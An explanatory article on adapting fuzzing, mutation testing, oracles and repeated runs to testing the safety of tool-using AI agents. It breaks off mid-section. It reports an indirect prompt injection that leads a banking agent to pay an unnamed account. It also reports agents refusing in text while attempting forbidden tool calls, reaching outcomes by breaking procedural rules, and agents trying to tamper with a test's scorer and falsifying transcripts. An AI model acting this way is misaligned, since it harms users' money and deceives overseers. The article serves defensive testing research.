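# Fuzzing, mutation testing and metamorphic testing for the safety of AI agents

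## What are fuzzing, mutation testing and metamorphic testing, and what changes when the program is an agent?

Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find failures. Mutation testing adds small faults to a program to measure how many its tests detect. Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs on related inputs, which helps when nobody knows the right output. Testers often combine these methods with coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, and with test amplification, which automatically generates new tests from existing ones.

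All of these methods were developed for ordinary programs, whereas an AI agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling software tools in a loop, together with the code around it. Agents can send email, edit files and move money, so their mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building such systems and found that testing made up the largest share of the work. Most of the evidence came from controlled evaluations, with much less from real engineering projects.

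### A banking assistant

Consider a banking assistant with four tools. It can read the user's messages, look up payees, transfer money and send email. The user asks it to pay Dana Reyes the £40 owed for dinner and to let her know. The model has no direct access to the bank. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The code around the model, known as the harness, runs the function and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next step. In outline the loop is short:

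```
trace = [user_request]
while True:
    step = model(trace)
    trace.append(step)
    if step.tool is None:
        return step.text
    result = run(step.tool, step.arguments)
    trace.append(result)
```

The list that builds up is the trace, the ordered record of one run: messages, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results. A safe run might leave these calls in it:

```
read_messages(limit=10)                        -> 3 messages
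find_payee(name="Dana Reyes")                  -> account D-417
transfer_money(account="D-417", amount=40.00)  -> sent
send_email(to="Dana Reyes", ...)               -> sent
```

The assistant acts unsafely if it pays someone the user did not name. It might confuse two payees, or it might follow an instruction that an outsider planted in one of the messages, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

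The example is a cut-down version of the bank in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of simulated environments for testing agents against such attacks. The full bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, making this mistake. The model was asked how much the user had spent on a New Year's gift. The transaction list it got back contained a planted instruction, and the model sent 10.99 to an account the user had never mentioned. The run still counted as a success on the user's question.

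The rule "someone the user did not name" is too simple for real banking. *AutoDojo* (2026), which sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much they leave open, includes a request to pay a bill whose details are in a text file. The agent gets the payee's details only through a document, just as it would get an attacker's instructions. In the running example, the user always names the payee.

### The methods on a small program

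The classical methods are easiest to see on a function of five lines, which approves or refuses a payment:

```
def approve(text, balance):
    amount = float(text)
    if amount > 0 and amount <= balance:
        return "pay"
    return "refuse"
```

**Fuzzing.** The simplest fuzzer enters random characters into `text`. Most random strings are not numbers, so the second line fails and the program crashes, which reveals a fault. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) named the method and first studied it systematically in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had logged in from home during a storm, and noise on the telephone line kept crashing standard programs. The three then wrote a random character generator and used it to test 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix. On each version they tested at length, between 24 and 33 per cent of the programs crashed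 or hung. The basic idea is older. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), programmers in the 1950s sometimes fed discarded punch cards to their programs.

Random strings seldom get past the conversion to a number, so they rarely test the comparison below it. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes two ways modern fuzzers deal with this. The fuzzers start from valid inputs, called seeds, and make small random changes to them. They also record which blocks of code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new blocks for further changes. Starting from "20" with a balance of 100, such a fuzzer soon tries "200", reaches the refusal for the first time, and keeps "200" as a new seed. This technique is called greybox fuzzing because it uses only this lightweight record of each run. Shafique and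 colleagues ran a random fuzzer and a greybox fuzzer on the standard human-written versions of ten Linux utilities and on versions written by a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 of them in the human-written code. The greybox fuzzer found more than the random one, but each caught failures that the other missed.

**Coverage.** Two tests, one with "20" and one with "200", execute every line of `approve` and take both branches of its condition. Statement coverage and branch coverage are then both 100 per cent, but neither test tries a payment of exactly the balance. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether they would catch a mistake in it.

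**Mutation testing.** To find that out, a tester makes copies of the program with one small fault each, called mutants. Suppose one mutant of `approve` has `or` in place of `and`, and another has `<` in place of `<=`. With "200" the original refuses and the first mutant pays, so the tests distinguish the two programs and "kill" that mutant. The second mutant gives the same answers as the original on both tests and survives. A further test with "100" kills it. Some changes make no difference to any input, for instance swapping the order of the two comparisons, and testers leave these equivalent mutants out of the count:

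mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The added test raises the score here from 1/2 to 2/2. Mutation testing goes back to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton, and the first publications followed in the late 1970s (Jia and Harman, *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, 2011).

Mutation testing relies on two hypotheses to justify using such trivial faults in place of real ones. The first is that when competent programmers write a wrong program, it is at least "close" to a correct one, as Budd, DeMillo and colleagues put it in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch all simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Jia and Harman report fair support for the coupling effect. In one experiment on small programs, tests that killed all the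 single-change mutants also killed over 99 per cent of those with two or three changes. Neither hypothesis was formulated with language models in mind. A developer writes an agent's harness and instructions, but nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and it is unclear what "close to correct" would mean for that behaviour.

**Test amplification.** A tool could create the missing test with "100" by taking the existing test with "200", halving the number, and checking that the new input kills the surviving mutant. In *A Snowballing Literature Study on Test Amplification*, Danglot, Vera-Perez and colleagues (2017) define amplification as automatically transforming a manually written test suite to improve some measurable property, such as coverage or mutation score. They proposed the term to cover work previously described by names like augmentation and enrichment. The earliest such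 work was a 1993 paper by Hamlet and Voas. They stress that a new input does not come with a correct answer. The tool can detect that the two programs disagree about "100", but it can't determine whether the bank wants to allow a payment that empties the account.

**Metamorphic testing.** A person can work out the right answer for `approve`, but for a program that finds the shortest route through a large road network, checking one answer can be as hard as computing it. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced a way to test such programs by deriving new tests from old ones and checking how the answers compare. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. Such a rule relating the answers is called a metamorphic relation. A program that gives 34 for one distance and 31 for the other has a bug, even if nobody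 knows the true distance.

Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that pass. In one of their examples, a faulty program searches a sorted list (4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40) and skips an entry when it moves to the upper half. It gives the right position for 25. The neighbours of 25, which are 18 and 40, should then be one place to either side, but searching for either one exposes the fault. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation more generally as a property that a correct program must have across two or more inputs and their outputs. A violation therefore proves that the program has a fault. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the program is correct, because both answers may be wrong in the same way.

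### Two meanings of "mutation"

Fuzzers mutate a program's inputs, while mutation testing mutates the program itself. A tester who changes "20" to "200" is looking for faults in `approve`, whereas one who changes `<=` to `<` is planting a fault to see whether the tests catch it. With the banking assistant, rewording a message in the user's inbox is input mutation, and deleting the instruction that forbids payments to unnamed people produces a mutant. Papers on agents use "mutation" for both, so a high count of successful mutations can mean either that the agent failed often or that the tests caught many planted faults.

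### Where agents break the assumptions

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, give an overview of what happens when testers carry these methods over to agents. Their central claim is that testing should rest on the trace, which they call the trajectory. Any agent can produce one, whether its model is open or closed, and many failures are visible nowhere else. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7 to 8 per cent of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. The article is an argument with a checklist for organisations attached, and it reports no experiments of its own. "Risk-free" is also more than a finite set of tests could establish. But its account of the obstacles is a good guide to five assumptions behind the classical methods:

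- a fixed input gives a fixed output;
- the branches of the code track the program's behaviour;
- a crash marks a fault;
- inputs have a grammar;
- a run is cheap.

The call `approve("20", 100)` returns "pay" every time, but the banking assistant might pay Dana on nine runs and a stranger on the tenth. A language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution. Zheng and colleagues note that outputs can vary even when developers make the model always take the most likely option, because of details of software and hardware. This variation makes all three methods less reliable. By chance, an input that caused a failure may pass on replay, a mutant may behave differently from the original, or two related inputs may give results that break the expected relation. Huo and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call traditional software deterministic.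 Shafique and colleagues had to replay their fuzzer's reports because some of the crashes and hangs depended on timing or on the state of the machine. But agents normally vary between runs, so testers need repeated runs and some statistics to reach a verdict.

The link between code and behaviour is weaker still. `approve` has separate branches for paying and refusing, but the agent loop above uses the same line to run a tool whether the money goes to Dana or to a stranger. One ordinary payment can execute nearly the whole loop, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would find no new coverage in the unsafe run and would discard the input. Huo and colleagues therefore want measures based on things like tool choices and traces, though they acknowledge that no accepted standard exists.

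Miller and colleagues classified each run as a crash, a hang or a success, where success meant only that the program ended normally. By that scheme, the Llama run that paid an unknown account succeeded, because it raised no error and gave the user an answer. The agent's closing message isn't reliable evidence either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, in which an agent may say that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Some failures also appear late. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. Comparing a trace with one approved sequence of steps is also unreliable, because a model may take an unexpected path that is entirely correct, as Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* points out. The tester therefore needs another way to decide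 whether a run was unsafe, which is itself a hard problem.

*Fuzzing BusyBox* (2024) credits much of the progress since the original random fuzzers to grammars, which describe well-formed inputs so that generated inputs get past a program's first check. Grammars help less with an agent, because it reads emails and web pages, where almost any text is well formed. A message is dangerous because of its meaning, and random changes to characters will rarely produce a dangerous one. Tool calls do have a fixed form, but it is too loose to help. In the version of AgentDojo's bank described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the function for sending money takes a recipient, an amount, a subject and a date, and the recipient can be any string, so a payment to a stranger is well formed.

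Fuzzing and mutation testing both require many runs. Even for ordinary programs, Jia and Harman count the computation needed to run every mutant against every test among the main barriers to mutation testing. For an agent, a modest experiment with 50 mutants, 100 tests and ten repeats of each combination to allow for random variation would take 50,000 runs. Huo and colleagues put the trace of a long task at more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and at that length the experiment would use more than 5 billion tokens. A payment to Dana takes far fewer tokens, but the experiment would still need 50,000 runs. Each run also needs a simulated bank, so that no real money moves, and the bank must start from the same state every time. Shafique and colleagues faced a similar problem when they fuzzed a command shell. Random input could launch other programs or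 even reboot the machine, so they ran the shell inside isolated containers.

### The harness is still ordinary code

These changes affect only part of the agent. The loop, the code that reads the model's tool calls, and any checks on their arguments are conventional software, and a tester can make their tests repeatable by replacing the model with a script that issues fixed tool calls. Suppose the developers of the banking assistant add a rule to the harness that blocks a transfer unless the account belongs to a payee named in the user's request. A fuzzer can feed that code malformed calls, branch coverage has the same meaning as in other conventional software, and removing the rule to create a mutant should make at least one test fail on the first run.

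The student developers in *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) divided the work in roughly this way. The study examined 99 reports from a university course in which 21 teams built applications around language models. Some teams wrote automated unit tests for the code that prepared the model's input and processed its output, but teams mostly tested the model's behaviour by hand. One course is weak evidence about professional practice, but the division follows from how these systems are built.

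Testing the harness with a scripted model can show that the rule blocks a payment to a stranger, but not how often the real model would attempt one. Nor can it show whether the real model would do harm in another way with a tool the rule does not cover, such as by emailing the user's account details. Finding out requires running the harness and the model together, as Anthropic observes of evaluating agents in general.

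## How can a test decide that an agent acted unsafely?

A test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether a run was acceptable. For `approve`, the oracle compares the word the function returned with the word the bank wants. When nobody knows the right answer, testers face the oracle problem, and metamorphic relations are one way around it. The problem is harder for agents because no developer can list every acceptable trace or every way of doing harm.

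Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software. They sorted the oracles by what a tester would cite to defend a verdict: a specification, the current code, a separate implementation, an earlier version, a crash or malformed output, criteria that a person supplied, or the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without any specification. The label "LLM as a judge" describes how an oracle reaches its verdict, but not what the verdict is based on. One judge might apply the bank's written payment policy, while another might rely on whatever it learned in training. A developer who disputes a verdict can check it against the policy in the first case, but has nothing to check in the second.

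The banking assistant's task is still to pay Dana £40 and let her know. Suppose it goes wrong in a different way on each of four runs:

- it pays a stranger and tells the user that it paid Dana;
- it tries to pay a stranger, the harness blocks the transfer, and it then pays Dana;
- it pays Dana but also emails the user's account details to an outsider;
- it guesses Dana's account number without looking it up, and happens to be right.

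### The agent's reply

The simplest oracle checks only the final message, so it passes the run in which the assistant paid a stranger and reported success. A refusal in that message is not reliable evidence that the agent acted safely either. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, made forbidden requests, and scored the text and the tool calls separately. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message on 266 runs, but on 211 of them (79 per cent) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7 per cent. When the instructions told the models to check authorisation first, the shares fell to between 1 per cent for Claude and 31 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2.

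Under the cautious instructions there were still 219 such runs, and 167 of them contained exactly one forbidden call. A model that opened one record, saw that it was sensitive and stopped would also make exactly one such call, although Cartagena and Teixeira think single calls are hard to explain as exploration. Whether or not the model was exploring, its final message would not reveal that it had opened the record.

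A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when given tools, so testing it as a chatbot isn't enough. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10 per cent (Command R 7B) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. All five models are small or older, so the rates are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

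*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a false report is not necessarily a lie. A log can show that a check failed, but not whether the agent knew this when it reported a pass. Where evidence of the agent's judgement is missing, the paper recommends the verdict "inconclusive". Safety oracles also need this verdict, in addition to pass and fail. For example, if the harness lost half the trace and the other half contains no payment to a stranger, the result should be inconclusive.

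### End-state checks

An end-state check ignores the reply and inspects the bank after the run. For the payment to Dana it can be very short:

```
def end_state_ok(before, after):
    new_payments = after.payments - before.payments
    return new_payments == {("D-417", 40.00)}
```

Comparing the simulated bank's final state with the correct one catches the payment to a stranger, however it came about, and always gives the same verdict on the same accounts. Most of the work is in preparation, because testers have to work out the correct final state for every task. The check passes the other three bad runs because the only new payment in each is £40 to Dana. Inspecting the outbox as well would expose the leaked account details, but not the blocked transfer or the guessed account number.

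Agents often reach the correct outcome by an improper route. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients. Agents using recent models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but 254 of those 921 runs (28 per cent) broke at least one procedural rule. This share rose from 11 per cent in the easiest settings to 45 per cent in the hardest. The most frequent problem was a missing permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most tasks, but 36 per cent of its completed runs broke a rule, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the choice of oracle can change which model looks better.

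Studies of older models found the same pattern. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" and puts it at about 27 per cent of GPT-5's successes. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on a customer-service benchmark contained a procedural violation. These shares depend heavily on how many rules the testers wrote and how strict those rules were. Skipping a confirmation counts as a violation, though it is much less serious than paying a stranger.

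### Checks at a dangerous function

Testers can also put the check inside the function that could cause the damage. A few lines at the start of `transfer_money` can compare the account with the one the user meant and record any mismatch before money moves, which catches blocked attempts as well as successful ones. The check adds almost no running time, but someone has to decide which functions are dangerous and which arguments are unacceptable.

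Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 checks of this kind. One type fires when a call lacks a required approval, another when a message goes to an unapproved outside address. Depending on the model, the checks fired on 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless runs. Cartagena and Teixeira's checks fired on 147 of 3,887 legitimate runs (3.8 per cent), 92 of them with DeepSeek V3.2. In one of these runs, the user wanted to verify a single setting, and the model retrieved it but then requested the entire configuration, including secrets. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a false alarm because the model showed no intent to leak anything, though a stricter tester might call it a real fault.

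A check on transfers misses the email with the account details and the guessed account number that turned out to be correct. It also can't distinguish a careful agent from one that rarely acts. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' study, but it called a tool on only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared a check for dangerous tool calls with the verdicts of four LLM judges on whole traces. The two approaches agreed about 81 to 85 per cent of the time, and each flagged runs that the other passed.

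### Rules over the trace

Whether a transfer is safe often depends on what happened earlier. A rule over the trace can express this:

for every transfer to an account, an earlier `find_payee` call returned that account for a name in the user's request.

A short program can test this on any recorded run. It catches the guessed account number, which the end-state check and the function check both miss.

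Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured how well such rules work without running an agent. They replayed runs published by AgentDojo's developers through a program that checks rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must happen. Their five general rules each required earlier approval for some class of risky action. On runs with GPT-4o, the rules fired on 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the figures were 97.4 and 79.2 per cent.

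The rule "a payment needs an earlier approval" objected to four in five harmless banking runs in AgentDojo, which makes it useless as an oracle for automatic verdicts. Its logic was sound, but AgentDojo's traces record no approvals, so it flagged every run with a payment, and making payments is the banking agent's job. Rules about where the payee came from did better, but an attacker can defeat them by writing into the trace. One planted line defeated a simple version of the payee rule on 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the lookup that produced it closed this gap without adding false alarms. The rules take little compute to run, so most of the effort goes into a harness that records approvals, times and the origin of each value. Rules of this kind still can't judge the meaning of free text, such as account details that the assistant has worked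 into a friendly email.

### Written contracts

A contract combines such checks into one explicit statement of what the agent must do. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) traces the idea to Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, which attaches preconditions, postconditions and invariants to software. For `transfer_money`, a precondition could be that the account belongs to a payee the user named, a postcondition that the balance fell by exactly the requested amount, and an invariant that the assistant never pays twice for one request. Meyer's conditions either hold or fail, but Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which *Agentic Behavior Engineering* describes as the closest earlier work, defines satisfaction probabilistically. This suits an agent whose behavior varies between runs.

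Some obligations require an agent to do something later. The assistant should email Dana after paying her, but it has not broken this obligation if the transfer has only just gone through. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) therefore gives the contract three states: idle until the transfer, active while the email is outstanding, and failed only once a violation is certain. A tester who ends runs early to save money will leave some contracts undecided.

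*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades each condition by what could break it. If "Never pay strangers" is only in the assistant's instructions, it fails whenever the model errs or planted text overrides it. If the harness enforces the rule, it fails only when the check has a bug. The model cannot break the rule at all if the transfer tool can reach only Dana's account. Repeated runs with the real model are therefore most useful for conditions that exist only in the instructions.

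Cartagena and Teixeira used their contracts to score forbidden calls and, in some runs, to block them. Blocking reduced how much private data reached the models' replies, but it did not measurably reduce the number of attempts, though their experiment could have missed a drop of less than about ten percentage points. If a bank used such a contract to block payments to strangers, an agent that kept attempting them would still pass a test that checked only the end state. Testers who want to know what would happen if the contract had a gap therefore need to count attempts separately from outcomes. A contract also takes a lot of work to write, and it misses any harm that its clauses don't cover.

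### LLM judges and ASEval

The email with the account details is hard to catch with fixed rules, because the assistant could word it in many ways. A language model can read the email and detect the problem. *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of judge to test OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run shell commands and edit files on a user's computer. The framework generates ordinary multi-step tasks, modifies them to create security risks, and runs each one in a fresh container.

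The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, receives written criteria for the risk under test and the whole trace (the user's messages, the agent's reasoning, every tool call and result, and the final reply). It returns one of four verdicts: triggered, refused, evasive or clarifying. A "triggered" verdict requires evidence of an observable action. For the banking assistant, a transfer to a stranger would count as triggered even if the reply was a refusal, and asking the user whose account it was would count as clarifying. A separate score from 1 to 5 covers any other security problem in the trace. This score matters because 14 per cent of the cases that never triggered the intended risk still scored below 4.

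Ma and colleagues tested OpenClaw with eleven models, running each risky case three times. On average, 22.9 per cent of the cases built with established attack techniques triggered the intended risk in at least one run. For cases designed around an agent's files, stored state and multi-step work, the average was 47.4 per cent, ranging from 15 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 78 per cent with Qwen3.5-35B.

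Those figures depend on the judge, so Ma and colleagues had 200 traces labelled by hand without reference to its verdicts. The judge matched the human labels on whether the risk had been triggered in 193 cases. It raised five false alarms and missed two real failures, for an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 93.2 per cent. The exact verdicts matched in 95.5 per cent of cases. However, Claude Opus 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the results, and a model may overlook the same things in both roles.

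Other judges do somewhat worse. In *DailySafe* (2026), the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety labels on 269 of 300 traces from everyday conversations. Some of the disagreement between judges and people probably comes from unclear cases, since the human annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026) gave tool calls exactly the same risk score 91.5 per cent of the time. An LLM judge also costs more than a rule, because it has to process a long trace after every run and people have to audit a sample of its verdicts.

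### When the oracle is wrong

A coded oracle can have bugs, and an ordinary test run would not reveal them. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited the oracle of τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents serve simulated shoppers and airline passengers. The oracle compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce, and also checks the agent's replies for required text.

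Chen wrote eight checks for the oracle. Five concern side effects. For example, scoring a run must not change the database, and scoring runs in a different order must not change the results. The other three use known answers: an agent that did nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer must also pass. To test the checks, Chen planted faults in the oracle, as mutation testing does in a program. Chen tried 21 faulty versions on the retail tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial domain. The fault measurably changed the oracle's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved an oracle that hid its own internal errors.

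The audit also covered a real defect that other developers had already reported. To work out the correct final state, the oracle resets the database, runs the reference solution, and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the first score, because the oracle records the agent's result beforehand. But Chen's own harness scored each run again after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself, and an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

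Chen replayed the recorded tool calls from 4,320 runs on a clean database. The correction changed 1,244 verdicts, or 29 per cent, from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass. The success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first to third of four agents. The error arises only when a harness scores a second time, so published τ-bench scores are not wrong by that amount. τ-bench measures task success, but in a safety test the same error would overwrite a payment to a stranger with the correct payment just before the check. Even the corrected figures may be too high, because the oracle accepts a required number inside a longer one, such as 40 inside 140.

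An agent may also be able to influence its own grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test had tried to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer. It also found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

### When refusal is the right thing to check

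Many safety tests count a refusal as a pass. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, examined when that is justified. Their method, LEST, derives tests from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a model behaves. From the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 they extracted 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias. Outsiders could test 29 of these by prompting the model, and refusal was the right check for only 11 of those. One of the other claims was that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a test in which a model complied would support the claim. The three researchers who made these decisions agreed only moderately, so the choice of check is partly a matter of opinion.

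LEST then reworded 97 harmful requests from an existing benchmark to produce 1,836 variants. Both models refused more than 95 per cent of the originals. A majority vote of three automated classifiers flagged 312 cases as ones where a model had refused the original but complied with a variant. People confirmed 19 of them. In 159 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in another 94 the reply did not really comply. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine refusal claims that the tests covered. At least one of those contradictions is debatable, because the case involved a list of ethnic slurs while the developer's claim was about results on a multiple-choice bias test.

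LEST tests models without tools, but the question it raises also applies to agents. If the user asks for something harmful, the agent should refuse, and the test must also confirm that it made no harmful tool call. Refusal is wrong when the request is legitimate and the agent encounters a planted instruction, so the banking assistant should ignore the instruction and pay Dana. A test that checks only for refusal would pass an assistant that refused every request, even though that assistant would be useless.

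### False alarms when unsafe runs are rare

Even an accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if unsafe runs are rare enough. Suppose that 1 per cent of the banking assistant's runs are truly unsafe. The judge catches 90 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Over 10,000 runs the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
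| Unsafe runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 495 (about 85 per cent) are false. A tester who treated the alarm rate as the failure rate would report 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true failure rate.

Even when a judge agrees closely with human labels, many of its alarms can be false if unsafe runs are rare. In Ma and colleagues' sample of 200 traces, about a quarter were unsafe and about 91 per cent of the judge's alarms were correct. The judge wrongly flagged five of the 150 safe traces, a rate of 3.3 per cent. If it kept the same error rates on an agent that was unsafe in 1 per cent of runs, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of whether stored memories make agents less safe, used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as its judge. The judge agreed with a human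 on 90.6 per cent of 855 comparisons and missed none of the 81 harmful effects, but 80 of its 161 alarms were false.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which amounts to:

true rate = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

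Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the tester believes the judge flags 5 per cent of safe runs and it really flags 6 per cent, the formula gives 2.2 per cent. If it really flags 4 per cent, the estimate falls below zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found the same problem in content moderation, where false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare. Testers therefore need to audit many safe runs as well as the alarms. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, relies less on the judge. It counts violations that fixed checks can verify and applies the correction only to the remaining runs.

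A judge that raises many false alarms is still useful when the goal is to find failures rather than measure how often they occur. Reading 585 flagged traces is much less work than reading 10,000, and it turns up 90 of the 100 unsafe runs. A judge that misses most failures is worse, because the runs it misses look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents handling real transactions. On one set of conversations it raised no alarms, and the true failure rate cannot be calculated from that result without human labels.

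## How many runs does a safety verdict need?

Even a perfect oracle checks only one run at a time. If the banking assistant pays Dana correctly once, the tester learns that it can do so, but not how often it will. A verdict on the agent has to put a limit on the rate of unsafe runs, such as "fewer than 1 per cent of runs on this task are unsafe". The number of runs needed depends mainly on how strict the limit is and how sure the tester wants to be.

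### Where the variation comes from

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 1, the software draws each token according to the probabilities the model computes, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. Replies can vary even at temperature 0.

This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the shape of the batch affects the order of the sums. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model chooses. The assistant's choice can therefore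 depend on what other users ask at the same moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draw. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and still found a source of divergence in the server's reuse of stored calculations.

Small differences between two runs of an agent can grow until one run succeeds and the other fails. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on 500 programming tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups, for 60,000 runs. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and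 solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, temperature 0 only moved the typical first difference from token 5 to token 56. It also cut that model's success rate with one harness from 31.4 to 20.4 per cent. A tester who chooses temperature 0 for repeatability may therefore be testing a noticeably different agent from the one users get.

Results also vary because of the agent's surroundings. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, rate limits, retries and timeouts as sources of variation. If `transfer_money` times out after the money has gone, the assistant might retry and pay Dana twice on that run, but pay only once on the next. Many tests also use a second language model to play the user or the attacker, and an LLM judge to score the result, and each adds variation.

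Testers who control the server can remove some of this variation. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, retested 55 cases in which batching seemed to have changed a small model's answer. The change recurred in 22 of them with ordinary serving software and in none with software whose sums do not depend on the batch. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot change the serving software. As Huo and colleagues point out, reproducing a failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run. This is valuable for debugging, but replaying one run a hundred times gives no more information about the failure rate than running it once.

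### How often safety outcomes flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label differed across the five seeds for 5 to 12 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and for 13 to 24 per cent at temperature 1.

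Some of those flips came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests at temperature 0, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of these. Kadadekar found a larger measurement problem in automated scoring, which flagged 63 answers as having changed with the batch, while a manual review confirmed only 17. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent of the comparisons. This rate is not directly comparable with Larsen's figures, which count any change among five replies, but the correction suggests that unaudited flip rates are too high. In Kadadekar's larger sample of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent. More of the flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than the other way (81).

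These were chat models. For agents with tools, the best measurements come from *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models in simulated workplaces where a second model plays an adversarial user. It repeated each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted the combinations that produced at least one unsafe action. The last column below shows what ten runs would have given if every combination had carried the same risk.

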